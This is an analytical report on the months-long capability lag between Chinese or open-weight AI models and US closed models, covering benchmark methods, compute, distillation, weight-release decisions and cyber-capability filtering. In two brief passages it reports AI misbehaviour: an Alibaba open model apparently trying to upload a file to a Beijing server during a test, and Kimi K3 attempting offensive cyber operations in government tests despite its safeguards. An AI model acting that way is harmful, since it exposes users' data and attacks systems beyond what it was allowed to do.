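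Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the closed American labs, because they want to be seen as close behind the best closed models. But he calls it naive to attribute their results to overfitting alone. Open-weight models are far behind on a few unusual tests, such as ARC-AGI-2 and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, but unexpectedly strong on many other obscure ones. He also points out that the skills developers care about change every 12 to 18 months, so a 2024 lag in mathematics and a 2026 lag in autonomous programming measure different things, even if both are called "the gap".

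### Objections to CAISI's method

*Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) includes a critique of CAISI's V4 Pro evaluation, written mainly by Brand. He argued that three benchmarks accounted for the large difference in points, and that each had a weakness. CAISI had run only some of the hacking challenges on V4 Pro and estimated the rest of the score statistically. Outsiders could not inspect PortBench. CAISI had also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

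Brand is right that the three benchmarks dominate. This is partly how the method should work, because tests on which every model scores near-perfectly provide little information about which model is better. But it also means the eight-month figure depends on far fewer tests than the 16 that went into it.

CAISI's later work weakens his specific complaints. GLM-5.2, another leading open-weight model, took the full set of hacking challenges and scored 39%, compared with about 70% for GPT-5.5, so that large gap does not depend on estimated results. CAISI's July comparison left out ARC-AGI-2 and still found a lag of six months. In May, CAISI had scored all the models on ARC-AGI-2 in the same way, so its departure from the leaderboard's method matters less for comparing them. CAISI had also committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 Pro look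 bad. The secrecy of PortBench remains a drawback, but developers could tune their models to a public version.

Brand's other objection, which is harder to answer, concerns elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get the best performance out of a model. CAISI gave every model the same simple software for running commands and the same fixed token budget. Developers train their models to work with more elaborate tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and Brand wanted each model tested with its preferred tools and prompts. Testing all models under the same conditions is fair in one sense, but it doesn't show what each can do at its best.

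Small choices of this kind can matter. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. If a model's chance of solving a problem falls from 97% to 90%, its odds fall by more than two-thirds, equivalent to over 200 points on CAISI's scale for that problem. CAISI guarded against some errors by running the Chinese models on its own servers and reproducing a published result from each developer.

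Better elicitation would not necessarily shorten the lag, because it could help closed models just as much. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to closed ones in true performance than benchmarks show, while Lambert thinks they are further behind. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give some support to Lambert's view. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic had built around its models.

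On balance, eight months is a better estimate of V4 Pro's lag than two months, because it is based partly on tests that DeepSeek did not choose and could not easily prepare for. It could still be off by a couple of months in either direction.

### Why an eight-point gap can be a four-month lag

Epoch AI measures the lag between open-weight and closed models with the ECI. Its formula has one more term than CAISI's. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

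σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. CAISI's formula in effect gives every task the same slope. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from an expected 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. An eight-point lead therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.9 on WeirdML and by more than five on ARC-AGI.

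In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been an average of three months behind since January 2023 (3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3). The average gap in score was seven points. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months and a gap of eight points. This slight increase is poor evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch AI had changed how it calculated the average.

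Epoch AI compares the eight-point gap to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, on 7 August 2025 and 23 April 2026. If the frontier takes eight months to rise eight points, it is odd that a follower eight points behind is only four months behind.

The measured lag depends largely on the date from which it is counted. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, just above GPT-5's 150. It would have matched or beaten the leading model until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind counting from that date, but more than eight months behind counting from GPT-5's release.

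Epoch AI's allowance for statistical error shortens the lag further. Epoch repeatedly resamples the benchmark results and recalculates every score. If the open-weight model beats an earlier leader in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch counts it as having caught up, even if its actual score is a little lower. In the October analysis, DeepSeek-V2 counted as matching GPT-4 with 125 points to GPT-4's 126. Without this allowance, the average lag for early 2026 would be six months instead of four.

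The gap in points depends on the score of the newest leading model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, the gap between the best open-weight and closed models grew from about six points to nearly eight, while the lag in time grew by only three days.

These conventions affect the date estimated for a fixed threshold. A GPT-5-class model must match GPT-5's score, so the lag has to be counted from GPT-5's release, not from the release of the model that overtook it. Adding Epoch AI's average lag of four months to GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives December 2025 for the first GPT-5-class open-weight model. On the May 2026 scores, however, no open-weight model passed 150 until Kimi K2.6 did in April 2026.

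The highest score rises in jumps, so a new leading model is the first to reach several levels at once. Followers reach its exact score last, which makes the lag especially long when the threshold is named after that model. GPT-5 raised the highest score from about 147, set by Grok 4, to 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached 148 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 passed that level, but open-weight developers took almost three more months to reach 150.

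### Unreleased models and levels not yet matched

All these lags start from the date the public learned of a model, but developers often finish training well before then. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They also estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after Fable 5 went on sale, but its lag would be 289 days if measured from mid-February.

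The correction is smaller if the follower also held its model back, because only the difference between the two delays changes the lag. An unreleased model changes the lag only if it reached the follower's level before any public model did. CAISI's July comparison included Mythos Preview, which was far ahead of GLM-5.2, but this did not affect the lag because GLM-5.2 was at the level of GPT-5.2, from the previous December. Epoch AI warns that its own estimate may be too short because it can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and so could miss an unreleased model that reached the follower's level earlier.

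Leaving out levels that no follower has matched yet also biases the average lag. Suppose followers match half of all new levels after three months and the other half after nine. Six months after a leading model's release, an analyst who averages only the completed cases will get three months, when the true average is six. The comparison of 17 benchmarks dealt with this by assigning each lag to the date when the open-weight model caught up. The result is the age of the levels that followers are reaching now, which can be compared fairly with earlier years. It is not an estimate of how long followers will take to match today's leaders.

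Cloutier and colleagues examined whether open-weight models are catching up with closed ones faster than before. Because benchmarks saturate, they used different ones for what they call the early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras. For each era, they measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era.

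The result rests on only three eras and is sensitive to the choice of tests. On their reasoning benchmarks, the original DeepSeek-R1 fell short of o1-preview, and an updated version caught up 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. On Raschka's index, the original R1 caught up after 130 days, or just over four months. Using Raschka's index instead would remove most of the apparent speed-up between the reasoning and agentic eras.

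The lag in a single skill can differ from these general lags. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but about four months behind in cyber skills.

The main general measurements are below. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while the others compare open-weight models with closed ones.

| Measure | Follower | Lag | How the clock runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models, 2023–2025 | 3.5 months | Average over score levels, with an allowance for statistical error |
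| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 without the allowance | Average standing lag |
| DeepSeek's self-reported results, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months | From release of the matching US models |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | From release of GPT-5 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | From release of GPT-5.2 |
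| Nine public benchmarks, 2026 | First open-weight model past each threshold | 4–6 months | From first closed model past the threshold |
| Eight private benchmarks, 2026 | First open-weight model past each threshold | 8–10 months | From first closed model past the threshold |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months | From release of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |
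| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December | From first public closed model at that level |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December | From first public closed model at that level |

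## When did Chinese labs reach GPT-5's level, and what keeps them months behind?

Chinese labs reached GPT-5's level in April 2026, about eight months after OpenAI released the model. They have much less computing power than American labs, which slows them down, but efficient methods, published research and distillation help them keep up. Most broad tests that measure the gap in months still put it at about four to eight, although percentage gaps on public leaderboards make it look almost closed.

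### April 2026, by three measures

CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about as capable overall as GPT-5. Two Chinese models passed GPT-5's score of 150 on Epoch AI's ECI on 20 April: a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, with 150.2, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6. Two weeks earlier, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had fallen short by less than a tenth of a point. AISI's tests of hacking skill also suggest that Chinese labs reached GPT-5's level in April. V4 Pro scored between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 narrow cyber tasks (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

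These measures are less precise than their close agreement suggests. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159. The interval for Kimi K2.5, released in January, goes up to 155, so that model may already have matched GPT-5.

A single test could support an even earlier date. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and CAISI scored it at 93% on a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, compared with 92% for GPT-5. But the model solved only 40% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, where GPT-5 solved 73.5%, and it was seven points behind at fixing software faults. The possible dates therefore run from November 2025 to April 2026. April is the better answer because a GPT-5-class model should match GPT-5 at more than high-school mathematics.

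The Longterm Wiki's date of 2026 for Chinese labs reaching GPT-5's level is correct, but its implied lag of one year would have meant August, four months too late.

### The Chinese frontier since DeepSeek-R1

Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. In that analysis, which covers models through 2025, Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The table shows the main Chinese releases since DeepSeek-R1 and the lag at the time of each.

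| Model | Developer | Release | Lag | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.3 months | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 6.7 months | ECI |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 5 months | ECI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI's benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI's benchmarks |
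| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months | ECI, preliminary |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | October 2026 | 1.7 months | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | October 2026 | 4.5 months | AISI's new cyber ranges |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | November 2026 | – | – |

The figure for Kimi K2 Thinking comes from comparing its ECI score of 145.6 with that of OpenAI's o3, which passed that level in April 2025. An Alibaba model from July 2025 scored slightly higher than Kimi K2 Thinking, so the best Chinese score on this index did not rise between July and November.

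Within days of Kimi K3's announcement, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated very different lags for the model on the Intelligence Index and the ECI. Agent work and short programming tasks, both strengths of Kimi K3, make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. The model was weaker on FrontierMath's hard mathematics problems, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. The ECI is the better guide to general capability because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, but the Intelligence Index may be closer to everyday usefulness.

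Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same base as Kimi K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the main difference is much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Raschka calculates a lag of 64 days for this model by counting to the day Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot had put the model on sale 12 days earlier, so the lab's own lag was 52 days, or 1.7 months.

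Even a lead this small can grow again quickly. In October, 佘's column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) cited an Artificial Analysis estimate that Kimi K3.1 Pro would cut the Intelligence Index gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to three. In early December, after new American releases, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the model 11 to 12 points behind the leaders.

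Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and kept its weights private. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba claims the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. This claim does not establish that Alibaba has caught up, because Chinese developers' own results have tended to imply shorter lags than CAISI's results have.

### Computing power

The United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 cited by Just Security. Much of the difference comes from US export controls, which bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips and have pushed them towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes China's deficit as large and growing, and says Chinese developers have tried to make up for it by smuggling chips and renting hardware abroad.

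Several of the organisations that stress this shortage also want tighter controls, including Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs. But according to the Hudson Institute, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also publicly called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions.

Chinese labs are also short of money, and Brookings notes that start-ups in particular have limited capital. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. This 23-to-one ratio probably exaggerates the gap in AI spending, since Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years.

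Besides the final training run, a lab needs computing power to test new ideas, serve customers and, for reinforcement learning, have the model attempt huge numbers of tasks. A lab short of chips must therefore choose between selling its current model and improving the next one.

### Doing more with less

Chinese labs have got surprisingly far with the chips they have. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ computing operations, about one-eleventh of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ used for GPT-5 and one eighty-sixth of the 5 × 10²⁶ used for xAI's Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 still scored only two points below GPT-5 and slightly above Grok 4. Epoch AI labels both American figures speculative, but even large errors would leave a wide difference.

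Some of the savings come from attention, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to the others. With standard attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Futurum Group analyst Brendan Burke says Chinese labs have found algorithms that cut the complexity of these calculations tenfold. He thinks the chip shortage forced them to look for such methods. Moonshot also saves computation by activating only part of its model for each piece of text.

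Efficient training doesn't always make a model cheap to use. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, but the difference ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

Chinese and American labs can use each other's published research. Chinese labs built on attention, which Google researchers described in a public 2017 paper, and American labs can adopt methods that Chinese labs publish. An efficiency advantage therefore lasts only until competitors copy the method, and then the lab with more chips benefits more from it. Anthropic concedes that Chinese labs have world-class talent, so a shortage of skilled researchers probably doesn't explain much of the lag.

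A simple calculation shows how computing power and efficiency could together produce a lag of months. Suppose the leader has k times as much computing power as the follower when it reaches a new level. Suppose also that the follower's effective computing power, counting both extra chips and better algorithms, grows by a factor of g each year. The follower then needs

ln k / ln g

years to reach the same level. National totals give k = 74/14, or about 5.3. If g is 3, the wait is 18 months, and if g is 10, it is about nine months. Epoch AI's average lag was seven months, which would need g to be about 17. National totals are only a rough guide to what individual labs have, but the result suggests that Chinese labs either improve very quickly or have some other help.

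### Distillation

That help could come from distillation. A lab can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, and can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work.

OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2026 that Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were distilling their models on a large scale. The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint warning that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They called distillation "the core—not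 merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless and credited the country's progress to its own science and technology. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. Moonshot said that Kimi K3's improvement came mainly from original changes to the model's architecture. Even if that is true, Moonshot could also have used distillation, since a lab can train an original architecture on another model's answers.

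Nobody has reliably estimated how many months distillation saves. scaling01 thinks it explains at least some of the Chinese models' capability but does not know how much. The leading Chinese labs began improving faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index between August and October 2025, which could mark the start of large-scale distillation. scaling01 doubts this inference, because followers may improve faster anyway and developers can train for the skills the index measures. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told DW in *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that Kimi K3's success owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources.

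Large models learn from trillions of tokens in their initial training, so billions of tokens copied through distillation could replace only a small part of that text. Copied answers are more useful in later training, when a lab uses far less text to teach a model to reason and act as an agent.

Events in the second half of 2026 are weak evidence on whether Chinese labs need distillation to advance. After Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, Chinese labs went more than two months without a major flagship release, and some commentators concluded that the labs could not advance without copying. But two or three months is a normal interval between flagships. 佘 argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro proved the commentators wrong, though Moonshot built that model on an existing base and could have used answers collected before the defences improved.

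### Why copying helps followers more than leaders

A frontier developer doesn't know in advance which ideas will work, so it may have to pay for ten experiments to find one that succeeds. A follower that learns from a paper, a product or a former employee which approach worked can pay for that one alone. Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, saves even more work because those outputs are examples of the skill the follower wants its model to learn.

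These savings shrink as the follower gets closer to the leader, and a lab that has caught up must pay for its own failed experiments. The speed at which a lab catches up is therefore poor evidence that it will overtake the leader.

A lab that copies another's model can still overtake it. It can use the computing power it saves for original research, or improve a copied skill further with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer without help from a stronger model.

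### Is the gap closing?

Much of the case that the gap is closing rests on percentage differences in score. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, compared with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, after averaging 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3%. User preferences also suggest that the gap is closing. In blind comparisons, developers preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

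The gap looks steadier when measured in months. CAISI's trend lines show American models about eight months ahead, and tomwong001 notes in *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* that the American and Chinese lines rise at about the same rate. scaling01 fitted ECI trend lines that show a six-month lag and never cross. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, six to seven months behind in cyber skills and about seven months behind in understanding furniture assembly from photographs.

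Some less familiar tests show a very large difference. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, while GLM-5.3 passed 0.4% and Kimi K3 passed none. An attempt must meet at least 95% of the grading criteria to pass, so a model could do much of the work correctly and still score zero.

The percentages are weaker evidence because they depend on where a scale starts. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro's 800 points are 37% below GPT-5.5's 1,260. Adding 10,000 points to every score would reduce that difference to about 4% without any change in either model. Strong models also score close together on saturated benchmarks, where they all approach 100%.

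Even if the lag in months stays constant, the gap in ECI points also changes with the pace of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. A six-month lag is therefore a gap of seven points at the faster rate and three at the slower one.

Even so, judging by the estimates in months, the lag probably shortened slightly in 2026 and is still several months on broad tests. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. AISI's estimate for cyber skills fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. The gap then broadly held, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

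Repeated results on the same private test would give clearer evidence of whether Chinese labs are catching up. On the private PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro had been two months earlier, so there was no sign of it there. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be more than eight months behind on this test if it only matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and no more than six months behind if it matched GPT-5.5, from April.

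The effect of distillation will be clearer once a Chinese lab trains a model from scratch with the new defences in place. If that model is still only a few months behind, distillation probably matters less than the American labs believe.

### What this means for a fixed lag

A projection that adds the same lag every time assumes that leaders and followers improve at the same rate. If the leader gains a points a year and the follower gains b, the lag changes each year by

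1 − b/a

years. The result depends heavily on which companies a forecaster compares. Leaving out Mythos Preview, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 18.1 ECI points a year and Moonshot 13.8. At those rates, Moonshot's lag behind Anthropic would grow by almost three months a year. Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year and OpenAI 14.3, so Z.ai's lag behind OpenAI would shrink by about a month and a half a year. After two years, a five-month lag would be nearly 11 months in the first case and less than two in the second.

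Forecasts that assume a fixed lag will therefore date future Chinese models too late if the gap is closing and too early if it is widening. Some observers expect it to widen. Ahmed (2026) warned in November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and the crackdown on distillation take effect.

Chinese labs may also take longer to match today's best American model than most of the lags above suggest. In July 2026, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind by the usual measure. But scaling01 projected that Chinese models would take 11 months from the announcement of Mythos Preview to match that model's estimated ECI score, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months.

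Chinese labs can catch up faster on a particular skill. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In AISI's tests on three new cyber ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Mythos 5, which Anthropic built on the same underlying model as Mythos Preview.

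## Why do open-weight models follow so closely, and could that stop?

Open-weight models follow closely because the best Chinese labs usually publish a model's weights soon after launching it. This could stop, since labs decide on each release separately. In November 2026, Alibaba kept its strongest model closed. But a single published model can give everyone a new capability, so a long delay would require nearly every capable developer to keep its weights closed.

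### A decision, not a level of skill

The Longterm Wiki's table puts "open source" in its own column after Chinese labs, as if open weights were a further stage of technical progress. But a developer that has finished training a model already has the weights and only needs to upload them. The date for open weights is therefore

date a developer reaches the level + time until it publishes

for whichever publishing developer has the earliest total. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's wait before publishing the weights accounted for only 12 of the 64 days of lag.

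The first Chinese and open-weight GPT-5-class models arrived at the same time. Two Chinese models passed GPT-5's ECI score in April 2026, and one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, had open weights (the other, from Alibaba, was closed). The Longterm Wiki's table instead has open-weight models reaching this level one or two years after Chinese labs.

Open-weight models can follow closely without a Chinese lab in the lead. Lambert (2026) recalls in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open models people talked about were once almost always Meta's Llamas. After Chinese labs took over, the lag behind closed models did not change much, by Raschka's count.

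### Why labs publish

A lab behind the leader gives up less by publishing its model's weights than the leader would, because the customers who will pay the most for the best model already buy it from someone else. Publishing also attracts users. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter passes software developers' requests to many companies' models and makes it easy to switch to a cheaper one, so these figures probably overstate the open-weight share of all AI use.

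Open weights also help Chinese companies win customers who don't want to send data to China, because those customers can run the model on their own machines. This doesn't fully protect their data. In October, the AI company Cohere said that one of Alibaba's open models had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

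Another motive is price competition. Any hosting company can offer a published model, which pushes its price towards the cost of running it. By Mozilla's figures, the best open-weight model on 1 September was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and cost 60% as much. Low prices hurt companies that depend on selling access to models, but can help those that earn their money elsewhere. Amazon rents out computing power and Nvidia sells chips, so both can profit when customers run free models.

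Publishing models also brings labs other people's ideas. Lambert writes that many Chinese labs build on one another's models, and that academic researchers do much of their work on the standard open model, which was first Llama and is now Qwen. Publishing may help labs recruit too, because researchers can show future employers and colleagues what they have built.

Chinese officials have encouraged at least some releases. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* promoted Kimi K3 before Moonshot had published the weights. The promotion is a sign of approval, but it isn't evidence that the state ordered or paid for the release.

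### Why they hold back

Competition from other hosts lowers the price of an open model but also takes customers from its developer, because those hosts did not pay to train it. Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Such a licence can keep law-abiding companies from taking the developer's revenue, but it will not stop a criminal from using the model. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August, which Mozilla identifies as the first list-price increase for an open model. DeepSeek may have needed the money, or it may have had more demand than its chips could serve.

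Alibaba's choices show how quickly a policy on publishing weights can change. A Korean forum post, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), reports that Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first of Alibaba's top-end Max models with published weights. Three months later Alibaba returned to its usual practice after this single exception, offering Qwen4-Max only through its own services and promising to publish smaller Qwen4 models instead.

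Alibaba did not mention releasing the Max weights in its launch post, so we can only guess why it withheld them. Revenue seems a likelier motive than fear of misuse, because Alibaba had already removed training data meant to improve the model's attack skills. The decision probably made little difference to users of open weights, because Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, while Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2, according to Stan.

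Developers outside China also published large models late in the year. The Next Web reported in October that the French company Mistral had released the weights of its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much.

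| Model | Developer | Launch in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | July | Published under a restrictive licence |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba, China | August | Published |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | October | Published in November, after filtered training |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | October | Published |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba, China | November | Kept closed |
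| Ergo | Amazon, United States | December | Published |

Ergo gives a rough idea of what would happen if Chinese labs stopped releasing open-weight models. Without Chinese releases, the open-weight lag on 3 December would have been about six months instead of three by Raschka's measure. The lag might then have grown, because Amazon would have had less reason to offer an alternative to Chinese models.

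### Kimi K3.1 Pro's filtered training

Moonshot tried to release a strong general model with less hacking skill than it could have had. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and from the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning, but kept general programming material. It wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

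Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, but it kept the released model's score below that of DeepSeek's model. Without it, the model would have had the highest score of any open model on this test.

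Filtering suits open weights better than refusal training. A model trained to refuse still has the skill, and a user can recover it by removing the refusals. If the model never learned the skill, the user needs suitable data and computing power to teach it. But filtering is limited because finding and exploiting software flaws draws heavily on ordinary programming ability. Even with the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Anthropic's Mythos 5 on AISI's three new cyber ranges.

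### What it takes to run a download

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. To run at a useful speed, the model needs all the weights in the memory of specialised chips.

Qwen3.8-Max uses only 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters, or about 4%, for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may use different parameters.

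Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 18 of these chips. They usually come in servers of eight, so a user would need three servers. Renting those 24 chips at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost $72 an hour, or about $1,700 a day. A company or an organised criminal group could easily afford this, but most hobbyists could not for long. Newer chips have more memory, so a user would need fewer of them.

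Running the model also takes skill. In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 23% named the difficulty of deploying and hosting open models as a challenge, and 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing. Users can avoid both problems by paying a hosting company, but the company could then monitor what they do.

Smaller models are much easier to run. A high-end gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold at most 64 billion parameters at half a byte each, less than a fortieth of Kimi K3's total. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that pace continued, a home computer could have run a model as capable as GPT-5 by about August 2026.

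Mozilla's more recent figures, for September 2026, don't settle whether it did, and they measure gaps in score rather than months. The best model that fits on one server was ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 points below. Someone with a single chip has to use a much weaker model than someone with several servers, so a forecast about lone individuals should give a later date than the day of release.

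### Why nobody can undo a release

When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic shut it off for all customers worldwide. Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3, because even if it deleted the files from its own page, other people could keep copies, share them and run them offline. They may not need to remove the model's safeguards. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, those safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations in government tests.

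A developer also cannot change copies that other people hold, so the best available open-weight model cannot become less capable. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, it can publish a safer version, but anyone can keep the old one. Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max did not affect the copies of Qwen3.8-Max already in circulation.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious is before a model's weights are published. Another is the supply of chips, which developers need to train large models and users need to run them.

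### The US debate

Kimi K3 renewed Washington's interest in restricting Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes the options officials considered in July, which included limiting government purchasing and issuing cybersecurity warnings to discourage companies from using Chinese models. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence.

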